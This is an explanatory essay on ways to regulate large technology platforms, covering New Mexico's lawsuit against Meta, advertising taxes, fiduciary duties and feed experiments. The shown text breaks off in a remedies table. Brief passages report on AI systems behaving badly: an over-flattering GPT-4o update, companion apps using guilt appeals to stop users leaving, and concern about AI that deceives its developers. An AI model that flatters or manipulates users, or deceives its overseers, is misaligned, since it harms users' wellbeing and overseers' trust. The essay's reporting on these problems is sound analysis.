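# Regulating Business Models or Regulating AI Capability and Infrastructure: Ways to Curb Large Technology Platforms

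## What each approach regulates

Large technology platforms are online services, such as social networks, video sites and search engines, that a few companies run for hundreds of millions of people. Governments that want to curb these companies have three broad options. Business-model regulation covers how a company makes money from its users: the data it collects, the advertising it targets and the features that prolong use. Capability regulation covers what a company's artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, or the resources used to train them. Infrastructure regulation covers the chips, cloud services, data centers and electricity that both social networks and AI models need to run.

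In the United States, much of the activity has come from state lawmakers and state lawyers, while Congress has repeatedly failed to pass online child-safety legislation (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, NPR).

### Meta in New Mexico

New Mexico officials have dealt with Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in two of these ways. In December 2023 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the design of Facebook and Instagram and its effect on children. A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Torrez relied partly on New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a UDAP statute, meaning a state law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices. He also claimed public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably harms the public and that a judge can order the defendant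 to abate. The state won on both claims, the second in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

Meta also has a data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico, a village south of Albuquerque, and public officials there have mostly welcomed it. State officials celebrated its expansion to nearly 2.8 million square feet in the New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Governor Susana Martinez Announces Latest Expansion of Facebook's Los Lunas Data Center* (2017). In February 2025 the village council approved up to six series of industrial revenue bonds, each for as much as $7.5 billion, to support two more buildings that could hold future AI hardware. The village doesn't lend Meta money under these bonds, which work as a tax break for the company. At the same meeting, according to the News-Bulletin's *Tax break; water deal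 for Meta Data Center*, the council kept Meta's water allowance at 500 acre-feet a year (almost 163 million gallons). It also lowered the guaranteed daily peak from 4.5 million gallons to 3 million and ended the data center's priority over other industrial users in a shortage.

The village made those decisions, but the state has authority over the site's electricity supply, because the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission must approve the contracts under which the utility PNM buys power for Meta. The commission's *Order for Continuance* (2021) concerns PNM's February 2021 application for approval of two power-purchase agreements and a storage agreement. The commission ruled that the agreements as drafted were not in the public interest and told the parties to find an alternative, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Facebook told to rewrite energy storage contracts for New Mexico data centre*.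 In 2025, PNM sought another 290 megawatts of solar power and about 268 megawatts of battery storage for the expanding site, according to its *Executive Summary*.

One state government thus had leverage over both Meta's apps and its servers, but through separate offices, and the law limits each office to its own question. In the power cases, the issue is whether other electricity customers end up paying to supply Meta, and PNM promises that they will not. The commission could hardly refuse a solar contract because of Instagram's effects on teenagers.

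### From personal data to advertising revenue

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 98 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Most users pay nothing, so the company depends on holding their attention and selling it to advertisers.

Meta records what people do in its apps, and its ranking algorithms use those records to choose which posts, videos and accounts each person sees next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness before the First Judicial District Court, testified that this large store of data lets the algorithms predict, moment to moment, what a user is most likely to engage with. Other features, such as notifications, bring people back after they leave. A graphic in an internal Meta presentation from May 2020 had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications"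 to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent." Time in the app also produces more data, which the algorithms can use to make better predictions.

Time turns into money through the ads that appear among the posts. The arithmetic is short:

advertising revenue = number of ads shown × average price per ad

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 12 percent more for each (Meta, 2026). Together, those changes would raise advertising revenue by about 28 percent (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28), which matches the growth in Meta's total revenue. Meta can show more ads when people use its services for longer, and personal data helps it charge more because advertisers will pay more to reach likely buyers. Neither figure isolates these effects, because Meta can also gain users or show more ads per minute, and ad prices move with the economy.

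A ranking algorithm can serve different goals. Narayanan told the First Judicial District Court that developers set the goal, and that Meta could direct its algorithms toward educational value, safety or what users say they want when asked. A regulator could therefore set rules for the goal without regulating ranking itself.

### From chips to AI products

AI products have their own supply chain, which starts with specialized chips that do the enormous amount of arithmetic modern AI requires. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, which need steady electricity and a way to remove heat, such as water cooling. The News-Bulletin reported that a Meta manager told the Los Lunas council the servers there need no water for cooling when the temperature is below 85 degrees. Meta and its neighbors may therefore both want water on the hottest days.

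Developers use the chips to train a model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well and then, in later rounds, until it follows instructions and works through problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In some bills, legal duties begin above a set amount of training compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and that five to ten American firms produce them.

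A trained model needs more work before it becomes a product. Companies connect it to other models, software and hardware, a step engineers call scaffolding, and use more computing power each time the system answers a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that scaffolding and this later computing both add to what a system can do, so its abilities and risks are not fixed when training ends.

Meta both sells advertising and builds AI computing infrastructure. When Meta (2026) announced its third-quarter results, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model." Capital spending that quarter was $34.91 billion according to EconoTimes, more than half of revenue. Operating income fell 37 percent even though revenue rose 26 percent, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed the pressure on profit to legal settlements as well as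 AI spending. Advertising pays for most of what Meta builds, so a rule that reduced its advertising revenue would leave it less for data centers unless it borrowed or cut other spending.

A product at the far end of the computing chain can also cause the kind of harm the state sued over. Meta has put chatbots into its apps, and Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, told the First Judicial District Court how adults and adolescents can misuse them for sexualized interactions. An AI developer with no social network, such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, operates only the computing chain, so rules about notifications on Instagram would not apply to it.

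### Where the three approaches act

| Approach | Target | Typical tool | Enforcer | Moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-model | Data collection, targeted ads, ranking, features that prolong use | Consumer-protection or nuisance suit; privacy or design rule | State attorneys general, privacy regulators | Usually once people are using the product |
| Capability | What a model can do, or the compute used to train it | Safety plan, test, threshold, license | Attorney general or specialist agency | During training or before release |
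| Infrastructure | Chips, cloud services, data centers, electricity, water | Export control, permit, power contract, moratorium | Trade officials, utility commissions, local councils | Before chips ship or a building opens |

Business-model regulation can intervene at several points in the advertising chain. In the New Mexico case, Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory and argued that a judge may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not close it or obstruct production. The First Judicial District Court accepted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, advertising and other content as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. On that view, the state can demand changes to the harmful features while Meta continues to sell ads. A ban on targeted advertising would go further because it would restrict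 the product itself. A limit on data collection would act at the start of the chain by restricting the data used for both ranking and targeting.

Capability rules apply to AI developers whether they make their money from ads or subscriptions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one example, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to submit plans to the state for testing and reducing the risk of mass casualties or of more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

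Infrastructure rules apply earliest in the computing chain and are often the least specific about how the computing power will be used. New Mexico lawmakers are working out how long a data center moratorium should last and what rules should follow it, ahead of a legislative session that begins in January 2027 (Gentin and Bates, 2026, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*). A general moratorium would delay a new data center whether its chips were meant to rank videos or train a frontier model, but it would do little about servers that are already running.

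### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

Either approach can also apply before or after harm occurs. A legislature or agency can set duties for companies in advance, or a state can impose liability afterwards through penalties, damages and court orders.

Advance rules give companies notice and can cover a whole industry at once, but their drafters have to foresee the harm. Liability relies on evidence, but somebody usually has to be hurt first. The cases against Meta brought out thousands of internal documents, and Isabel Sunderland of Issue One, a political-reform group, told Bond that these would help lawmakers write better policy. The First Judicial District Court explained that damages apply to past conduct and an injunction only to future conduct, and that a New Mexico judge can act against a harm that has not yet occurred if it is highly probable. The judge readily found that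 features which encourage use at all hours would make teenagers lose sleep. It would be much harder to show that a disaster some future AI model might cause is highly probable, so people who worry about frontier models have a reason to prefer advance rules.

Suits against platforms must also overcome Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for content that other people post. State lawyers therefore target design choices, such as notifications and ranking goals, that the company made itself. The First Judicial District Court accepted this distinction between design and user content for the nuisance claim.

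Advance rules and liability can overlap. SB 1047 required safety plans before a disaster and let the state attorney general sue for damages after one. Meta's August 2026 child-safety settlement with 47 states resolved claims about past conduct, but it also set time limits, age checks and night-time blocks that the states want the rest of the industry to adopt. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bond that this was an unusual way to regulate and that legislation and agency rulemaking come with safeguards for constitutional rights.

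### Different aims

"Curbing platforms" can mean reducing harm to users, reducing corporate power or reducing the danger from advanced AI. People who call for it may therefore want different measures, or want the same measure for different reasons.

Torrez's case against Meta was about harm to users, and the First Judicial District Court kept its focus on that harm. The judge wrote that the court had to abate the nuisance without making Meta's platforms uncompetitive or unfeasible, a condition that nobody trying to weaken Meta would have chosen. Corporate power came up more directly in September 2026, when Torrez backed two legal challenges to Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico. The challenges raised narrow legal questions about the timing of an air-permit hearing and the approval of an emergency well, but in a statement carried by KANW's *New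 Mexico AG backs environmental groups challenging Project Jupiter* (2026), Torrez objected to officials bending the rules for "a powerful applicant."

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on large developers rather than on particular models. They are concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that act with unprecedented autonomy, deceive their developers, or help people mount large cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Because experts disagree about how serious these risks are and when they will arise, Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to better inform the public and policymakers. This aim is more modest than shrinking a company, and it calls for disclosure more than penalties.

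Many infrastructure rules have a local purpose that fits none of these headings. The water agreement in Los Lunas, for example, protects the village's supply. It may constrain Meta, but the council that approved it was also voting to help the company expand.

The aims can also conflict. Meta's settlement includes age checks, which are meant to protect children. Bond reported that Jain and other privacy advocates are skeptical of them because a company that must verify ages may collect more data from everyone who uses its apps.

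## The argument that the business model is the source of the harm

Critics of advertising-funded platforms argue that harmful design persists because it is profitable. A feature that keeps a teenager scrolling at midnight raises advertising revenue even if the teenager would be better off asleep. If a regulator forbids that feature, the company will still have a reason to invent another, so the critics want the law to change the incentive.

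### Attention, data and consent

In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, the law professor Jack Balkin describes a trade in which people get free communication services in exchange for letting companies collect and analyze their data. Material that provokes strong emotion often holds attention best, even when it is false or polarizing, so the companies have a financial reason to show it. Balkin's main worry is manipulation, which he defines as persuasion that preys on people's emotional weaknesses or ignorance, leaves them worse off and benefits the persuader. Under this definition, an ad that helps someone find better shoes isn't manipulation.

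Balkin thinks users' agreement to the trade is poor evidence that they benefit from it, although many economists would accept it as evidence. The company knows a great deal about its users, who know almost nothing about the company. Users also can't judge the risk of giving up one more piece of data, because the danger comes from combining it with other data. And data about one person helps a company make predictions about friends and strangers who never agreed to the trade.

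In *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, Shoshana Zuboff (2021) attributes the harm to surveillance capitalism, her term for an economic order built on secretly taking and manipulating human data. In her account, Google worked out in 2001 how to use the traces people left while searching to predict which ads they would click, and Facebook acquired the method when it hired the Google executive Sheryl Sandberg in 2008. Better predictions required more data, and what companies learned from it let them target people and influence their behavior. Zuboff concludes that content moderation treats symptoms and that breaking up the companies would leave the underlying business untouched. She wants lawmakers to act against data extraction, which she says would remove the financial motive for surveillance without restricting anyone's speech.

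Zuboff's argument explains targeting better than it explains the pursuit of attention. Commercial television sold viewers' time for decades while knowing little about individual viewers. A platform that could no longer collect personal data could still place running-shoe ads beside videos about running. Limits on data would probably lower the price of each ad and make the ranking less accurate, but the platform would still earn more from longer visits.

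Meta's own documents support part of the case. According to internal research from June 2023 quoted by the First Judicial District Court, "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of the teenagers using Instagram over a week showed behavior associated with problematic use. These records are good evidence that Meta ranked for engagement and knew that some teenagers had trouble stopping, but weaker evidence that advertising was the reason. A company with a different source of income might also want teenagers to choose its app over others.

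### Banning, taxing or adding a duty of loyalty

People who accept the incentive argument disagree about the remedy. In 2021 a coalition of advocacy groups began a campaign to ban ads targeted with personal data, which it called surveillance advertising. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced a bill to do this, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, in January 2022, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill would still have allowed companies to match ads to the content of a page or to a broad location such as a city.

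In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson would keep targeted advertising legal but make it much less profitable. They propose a flat 50 percent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, starting with revenue from the United States. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries. Subscription income would be exempt. Their stated aim is to change how platforms earn money, not to raise public funds.

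They also doubt that more competition would help. They would expect the same effects on mental health and misinformation if a court split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and all three sold ads as before. The economist Paul Romer has proposed a different tax, partly to break up large companies. Its rate would be zero on the first $5 billion of digital ad revenue and rise in steps after that. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?*, a company with $60 billion in such revenue would owe roughly $22 billion a year, but two companies with $30 billion each would owe only $5 billion apiece, so splitting would save about $12 billion.

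Existing taxes are far smaller. ITEP, a tax-policy research group, reports that Maryland charges between 2.5 and 10 percent, depending on a company's global revenue, and that Utah has applied its 4.7 percent sales tax to targeted ads. Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user. The Chicago tax is the same whether a user spends five minutes or five hours a day on an app, so it doesn't reduce the company's incentive to keep users on the app longer.

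ITEP also points out that most states tax at least some online subscriptions but not the advertising that pays for free services. Netflix collects sales tax on its monthly fee in those states, while a social network can supply its content untaxed. Their tax systems therefore slightly favor the model that Acemoglu and Johnson want to discourage. A modest advertising tax might do little more than remove this advantage.

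### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Balkin opposes a ban on targeted advertising, which he thinks would raise serious First Amendment problems. His alternative is based on the law of fiduciaries, people such as doctors and lawyers who are legally required to act in good faith toward those who depend on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) extended this idea to companies that hold people's data, which he called information fiduciaries.

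Such a company would owe its users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. The first two would require it to protect their data and to share it only with others who accept the same obligations. Loyalty would forbid it to profit at users' expense, which for Balkin includes using their data to addict or manipulate them. The duties would apply whatever the privacy policy said, even if users had clicked "I agree." But selling targeted ads would not by itself breach them. Balkin accepts that this leaves a "perpetual conflict of interest" between a platform and its users, and he wants the law to limit how the company can act on it.

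Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen attack the information fiduciary proposal over that conflict. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they fear that it would encourage complacency about the platforms' power. In a *Symposium* post summarizing their case, they begin with the duties that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe to shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and Khan and Pozen don't see how the law could settle the conflict in users' favor without dismantling the advertising model. As long as advertisers are the only paying customers, the company has little economic reason to put users first.

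Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors fails. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat them, but Facebook doesn't need to follow people across the internet to pass messages between friends. It chose to require that data in exchange for its service. They add that surveys found more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know the company classified their interests and traits, whereas a patient or client normally understands and approves the main terms of the relationship.

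Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), and barnoldlaw reproduces his summary in *Fiduciaries* (2020). He argues that fiduciary duties are fully consistent with what managers owe shareholders and will transform existing business models once in force. He also argues that they would not replace competition law, and that competition policy alone might make some threats to privacy worse. In return for legal immunity for what users post, he would also require platforms to let other applications connect to their services and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

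The law professor Andrew Tuch gives the corporate-law part of the answer in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The new duties would bind the company, while the existing duties to shareholders bind its directors. Investment advisers already work this way. Goldman Sachs, for example, owes fiduciary duties to the investors it advises, and its directors can't excuse a breach by saying it made money for shareholders, because Delaware law requires directors to keep the company within the law. Tuch adds that if strong duties would force fundamental changes on the platforms, Khan and Pozen ought to welcome them.

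Tuch's reply refutes the claim that the two sets of duties can't coexist, but not the point about financial incentives. Under a duty of loyalty, the company would still earn more from a manipulative feature than from a harmless one, and the duty would restrain the company only as far as its managers expected courts to enforce it.

### A feature worth $3.65 million a year

A hypothetical example makes the difference between these remedies easier to see. Suppose a new feature keeps 1 million teenagers on an app for 5 more minutes a day, and each minute brings in $0.002 of advertising revenue. The feature then earns

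1,000,000 × 5 × $0.002 × 365 = $3.65 million a year.

In the simplest case, the feature costs nothing to run and the company cares only about its average profit. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the state will penalize the company, a penalty of F dollars has an expected cost of 0.1 × F a year. The feature stops being worthwhile only when F exceeds $36.5 million, which is what it would earn in ten years, the period in which the company would expect to be caught about once.

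Better enforcement lowers the penalty needed to deter violations. If a clear duty of loyalty made the state's case easier to prove and raised the yearly chance of a penalty to 50 percent, any penalty above $7.3 million would be enough. Lawmakers can learn little from the size of a penalty without some idea of how often companies pay it.

A 5 percent tax on advertising revenue would leave the company with about $3.47 million. Because the feature costs nothing to run, it would stay profitable at any tax rate below 100 percent. A ban on targeting that halved the revenue from each minute would leave $1.825 million, so the company would drop the feature only if running it cost more than that each year. The 50 percent tax that Acemoglu and Johnson propose would have the same effect on this decision, but the company could keep collecting data.

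| Measure | Yearly revenue left from the feature | When the company would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.65 million | Running cost above $3.65 million |
| Penalty, 10% yearly chance | $3.65 million, less one-tenth of the penalty | Penalty above $36.5 million, if the feature is costless |
| 5% revenue tax | $3.47 million | Running cost above $3.47 million |
| 50% revenue tax | $1.825 million | Running cost above $1.825 million |
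| Targeting ban that halves revenue per minute | $1.825 million | Running cost above $1.825 million |
| Cap that prevents the extra minutes | Zero | Any running cost at all |

A cap on daily minutes directly limits how much of a teenager's time the company can sell. But it helps only teenagers who would otherwise exceed it, and it gives the company no reason to improve the time they still spend. It may even encourage the company to show more ads per minute.

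Acemoglu and Johnson's tax looks more effective when a company is choosing between whole business models. Suppose a service earns $100 a year per current user from advertising. If it charged a subscription instead, it would lose everyone who refused to pay and earn an average of $60 per current user. A 5 percent tax would reduce its advertising earnings to $95 per user, so it would keep advertising. A 50 percent tax would reduce them to $50, making the subscription more profitable. Brookings warns that platforms might instead raise their ad prices. Local restaurants and other small advertisers would then bear much of the cost, and the platforms would have less reason to change.

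### Experiments with feeds and accounts

Researchers can't randomly assign Instagram to be funded by subscriptions, so they have tested parts of the argument separately. One part is that ranking for engagement makes people stay longer. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, with Meta's cooperation, around the 2020 American election. They studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users, all consenting. For three months, some users kept the usual ranked feed and others saw the newest posts first.

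The chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a ninth. Facebook participants with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the site than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). If revenue had fallen in proportion, switching every user to a chronological feed would have been very expensive for Meta.

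The social effects were harder to find. People with chronological feeds saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political polarization and knowledge didn't change measurably. This counts against the simple claim that engagement ranking divides people, at least over three months in which everyone else's feed stayed the same. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking system around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison wasn't entirely with Facebook's normal feed.

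A more recent experiment may help explain the result. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people onto the ranked feed increased their engagement and shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving people off it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the ranking stopped. Turning an algorithm off may therefore not undo its earlier effects, and the 2020 study tested only what happens when the algorithm is turned off.

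Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual posts. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based ranking showed them more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. The study is some of the best evidence for Balkin's view that what holds people's attention can differ from what they value.

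Few users will change the feed themselves. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states leaves the ranked feed as the default for teenagers and requires only reminders that a chronological feed is available. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, speaking in Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), said a "vanishingly small fraction" of users use such options.

Other experiments have tested whether less use makes people feel better. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating gave the average user about an extra hour a day. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the experiment, people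 who had deactivated used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group, so some of them apparently found they had been using it more than they wanted.

A much larger trial found smaller effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison group deactivated theirs for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Further analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

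These small averages could hide large effects on a minority, and they come from adults, while the state cases concern teenagers. A deactivation trial also removes the entire service, including messages from friends, so it can't separate the effects of advertising from those of social media in general. Deactivating an ad-free Instagram might have produced the same result.

Self-control problems are another reason to doubt that time spent measures value. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users, paying some to reduce their use and giving others a tool to set their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. The voluntary limits cut use by about 16 percent.

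### Subscription services also want people's time

Netflix is a counterexample to the incentive argument. It played the next episode automatically for years before it sold any advertising, and in 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors that the company was competing with sleep. A subscription service also benefits from heavy use, because people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. If lawmakers pushed every social network to charge a subscription, endless feeds and late-night notifications might survive.

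Still, an advertising company earns something from every additional minute of use, while a subscription company benefits from longer use only to the extent that it prevents cancellations. If a customer is already certain to renew, the subscription company earns nothing more from the extra viewing and has to pay for the extra video. Subscriptions should therefore weaken the incentive to prolong use without removing it, and the effect will be smallest for customers who are close to leaving.

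Economic theory gives this argument some support. *オンラインビジネスモデル、デジタル広告、およびユーザーの厚生*, a post on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2024), quotes the abstract of a paper by Acemoglu and three co-authors. In the paper's model, some users believe that digital ads are more informative than they are, and users are worse off when a platform earns its money from advertising than when it sells subscriptions. The model shows how advertising could harm people, but not how many real users make this mistake or how much they lose.

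Subscriptions may not end surveillance either. Balkin notes that letting people pay to avoid ads doesn't stop a company from collecting their data, which others can then use to manipulate them elsewhere. A law that moved platforms to subscriptions would still need privacy rules if it was also meant to prevent surveillance.

### Chatbots

Chatbot companies mix these sources of income. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models. In January 2026 it announced that it would also test ads for American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said the ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month, its competitor Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads, partly because advertising would create an incentive to maximize engagement. Meta connected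 its chatbot to its main business in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize their ads and feeds in most countries.

The economics of a chatbot differ from those of a social network because every reply uses computing power. If an extra minute of conversation brought in $0.002 from ads but cost $0.003 to produce, the company would want a free user to leave sooner, unless it expected to sell them a subscription. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee also costs the company more the more they talk. As computing gets cheaper or ads get more valuable, extra minutes could become profitable, and a company running a chatbot with ads would then have the same reason as Instagram to prolong each visit. Acemoglu and Johnson expect generative AI to make individualized advertising more profitable.

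Design can encourage overuse even without that motive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had relied too much on short-term approval. Advertising couldn't have been the cause, since ChatGPT carried none at the time. A system that learns from what people like in the moment can drift toward pleasing them at their expense, regardless of who funds it.

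Companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners and often charge subscriptions, give more direct evidence that products are designed to prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular apps. In about two-fifths of cases, the app replied with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss out. The researchers then tested such replies on American adults in controlled chats, and the most effective produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. The same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which matters more to a company that depends on renewals than to one paid by the minute.

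## State lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI

To sue a company whose business rewards bad design, a state has to show that the company broke a law. States have mostly relied on general laws against deceiving consumers or harming the public. A deception claim usually ends in penalties and an order to stop misleading people, while a public nuisance claim lets a judge order changes to whatever is causing the harm. New Mexico took both kinds of claim against Meta to trial.

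### Investigation and evidence

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act lets the attorney general demand documents from a company before suing it. Torrez's investigators also opened Facebook and Instagram accounts that appeared to belong to children and recorded what strangers sent them. After Torrez sued, Meta moved the case to federal court for a time and argued that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over it. The state judge, Bryan Biedscheid, rejected that argument in June 2024 and issued the final judgment on August 6, 2026, 32 months after Torrez filed the complaint.

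Judge Biedscheid split the trial in two. From February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury heard the deception claim and had to decide whether Meta's statements to young users left out or misrepresented risks. Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury over three weeks in May. He kept most of the evidence about statewide harm for the second trial so that jurors wouldn't confuse the two claims.

Internal documents are especially useful in a deception case because they show what a company knew while it was reassuring the public. According to the First Judicial District Court, Meta found in tests in June 2019 that Instagram would recommend similar accounts to people who followed children. According to the same document, 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who befriend children to abuse them) were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the People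 You May Know feature was responsible for 80 percent of improper connections between adults and minors. Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like."

Meta published reports on how much content broke its rules, but Biedscheid found that they didn't adequately disclose the risks to young people. The reports were hard to find in the apps. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, said the reports measured how well Meta's systems detected problems, which could be very different from how often teenagers encountered them.

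### Counting to $375 million

The jury found 75,000 violations and chose the highest penalty the law allows for each:

75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million.

The definition of a violation matters as much as the dollar amount. Biedscheid told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. According to Meta's data, an average of 180,116 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's count equals about 42 percent of that average, although the total number of teenagers who used Instagram over those years must have been higher than the average, since some turned 18 and others joined.

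If the jury had counted all 180,116 people, the penalty would have been about $901 million. If the law had counted misleading statements instead of misled people, and the jury had found 100 statements, the penalty would have been $500,000. The size of a penalty can therefore depend more on what a state chooses to count than on how badly the company behaved.

A $5,000 penalty is severe compared with what Meta earns from one teenager. At the $0.002 a minute assumed in the earlier example, someone who spends two hours a day on Instagram brings in about $88 a year, so the penalty equals about 57 years of that advertising revenue. But $375 million is small for the company as a whole. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (DLN News, 2026), and at that rate it takes in $375 million in a little over 16 hours.

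The deception verdict is also limited because it punished Meta for what it told people and what it left out. A company can fix that by disclosing the risks without changing the product, so the state needed the nuisance claim to change the product itself.

### The nuisance trial

A public nuisance has to affect the public, and Meta argued that Facebook and Instagram are private services. Biedscheid answered that the harm had spread into schools, hospitals and police work. An assistant principal testified that students constantly checked social media in class. A police commander said officers needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in New Mexico, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them first.

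The state also had to connect Meta to the decline in teenagers' mental health. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts said scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid considered their analysis too restrictive because it left out much of the relevant evidence.

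Ward's estimate is weaker than it sounds because statistical adjustments can't fully determine whether heavy use makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time online. The deactivation experiments avoid that problem and found small average effects, but they studied adults. Ward's figures also cover social media in general, not just Meta's platforms. In a 2024 Pew study that Meta put into evidence, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent used TikTok and 50 percent used Instagram.

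Judge Biedscheid did not rely on the exact percentages because he considered harm highly probable from the apps' design alone. Meta had to be a substantial cause of the harm, but not the only or largest one. Several educators testified that Instagram gave them more trouble than other apps.

### The factory and its pollution

Meta's lawyers compared its apps to a polluting factory, and the comparison shaped the remedy. They used it to protect production and to argue that a factory owner must repair existing harm but need not pay for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid accepted both arguments.

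Judge Biedscheid's comparison of Meta to a factory first helped the state. The judge reasoned that harm from Meta's apps spreads to families, classrooms and hospitals, just as smoke from private land becomes a public problem when it drifts over a town. The comparison then helped Meta, because the judge treated advertising and posts as the factory's product and didn't want to interfere with production.

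But a factory can often put a filter on its chimney without changing what it makes. On Instagram, the ranking algorithm chooses the content that earns money and, according to the state, also causes some of the harm. If a court sees ranking as part of making the product, it will struggle to treat it as pollution. Biedscheid acknowledged in a footnote that the analogy might not hold up over time.

For repairs, Meta must pay $567 million into an abatement fund, in addition to the penalty. Of that, $420 million goes to treatment for young people, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist. The judge also reduced the amount to reflect other companies' share of responsibility and refused to fund new hospitals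 or clinics.

The fund is one of the parts of the judgment more vulnerable on appeal. New Mexico's nuisance statute doesn't provide for damages, so Judge Biedscheid treated the money as advance payment for removing the nuisance. He found no earlier New Mexico case with such a fund and relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a California case in which paint companies had to pay to remove lead paint. Meta's obligations last five years from the judgment, but that period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

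### What the judge ordered and refused

| Subject | Ordered for New Mexico | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined for users under 18 | Changes to infinite scroll and autoplay |
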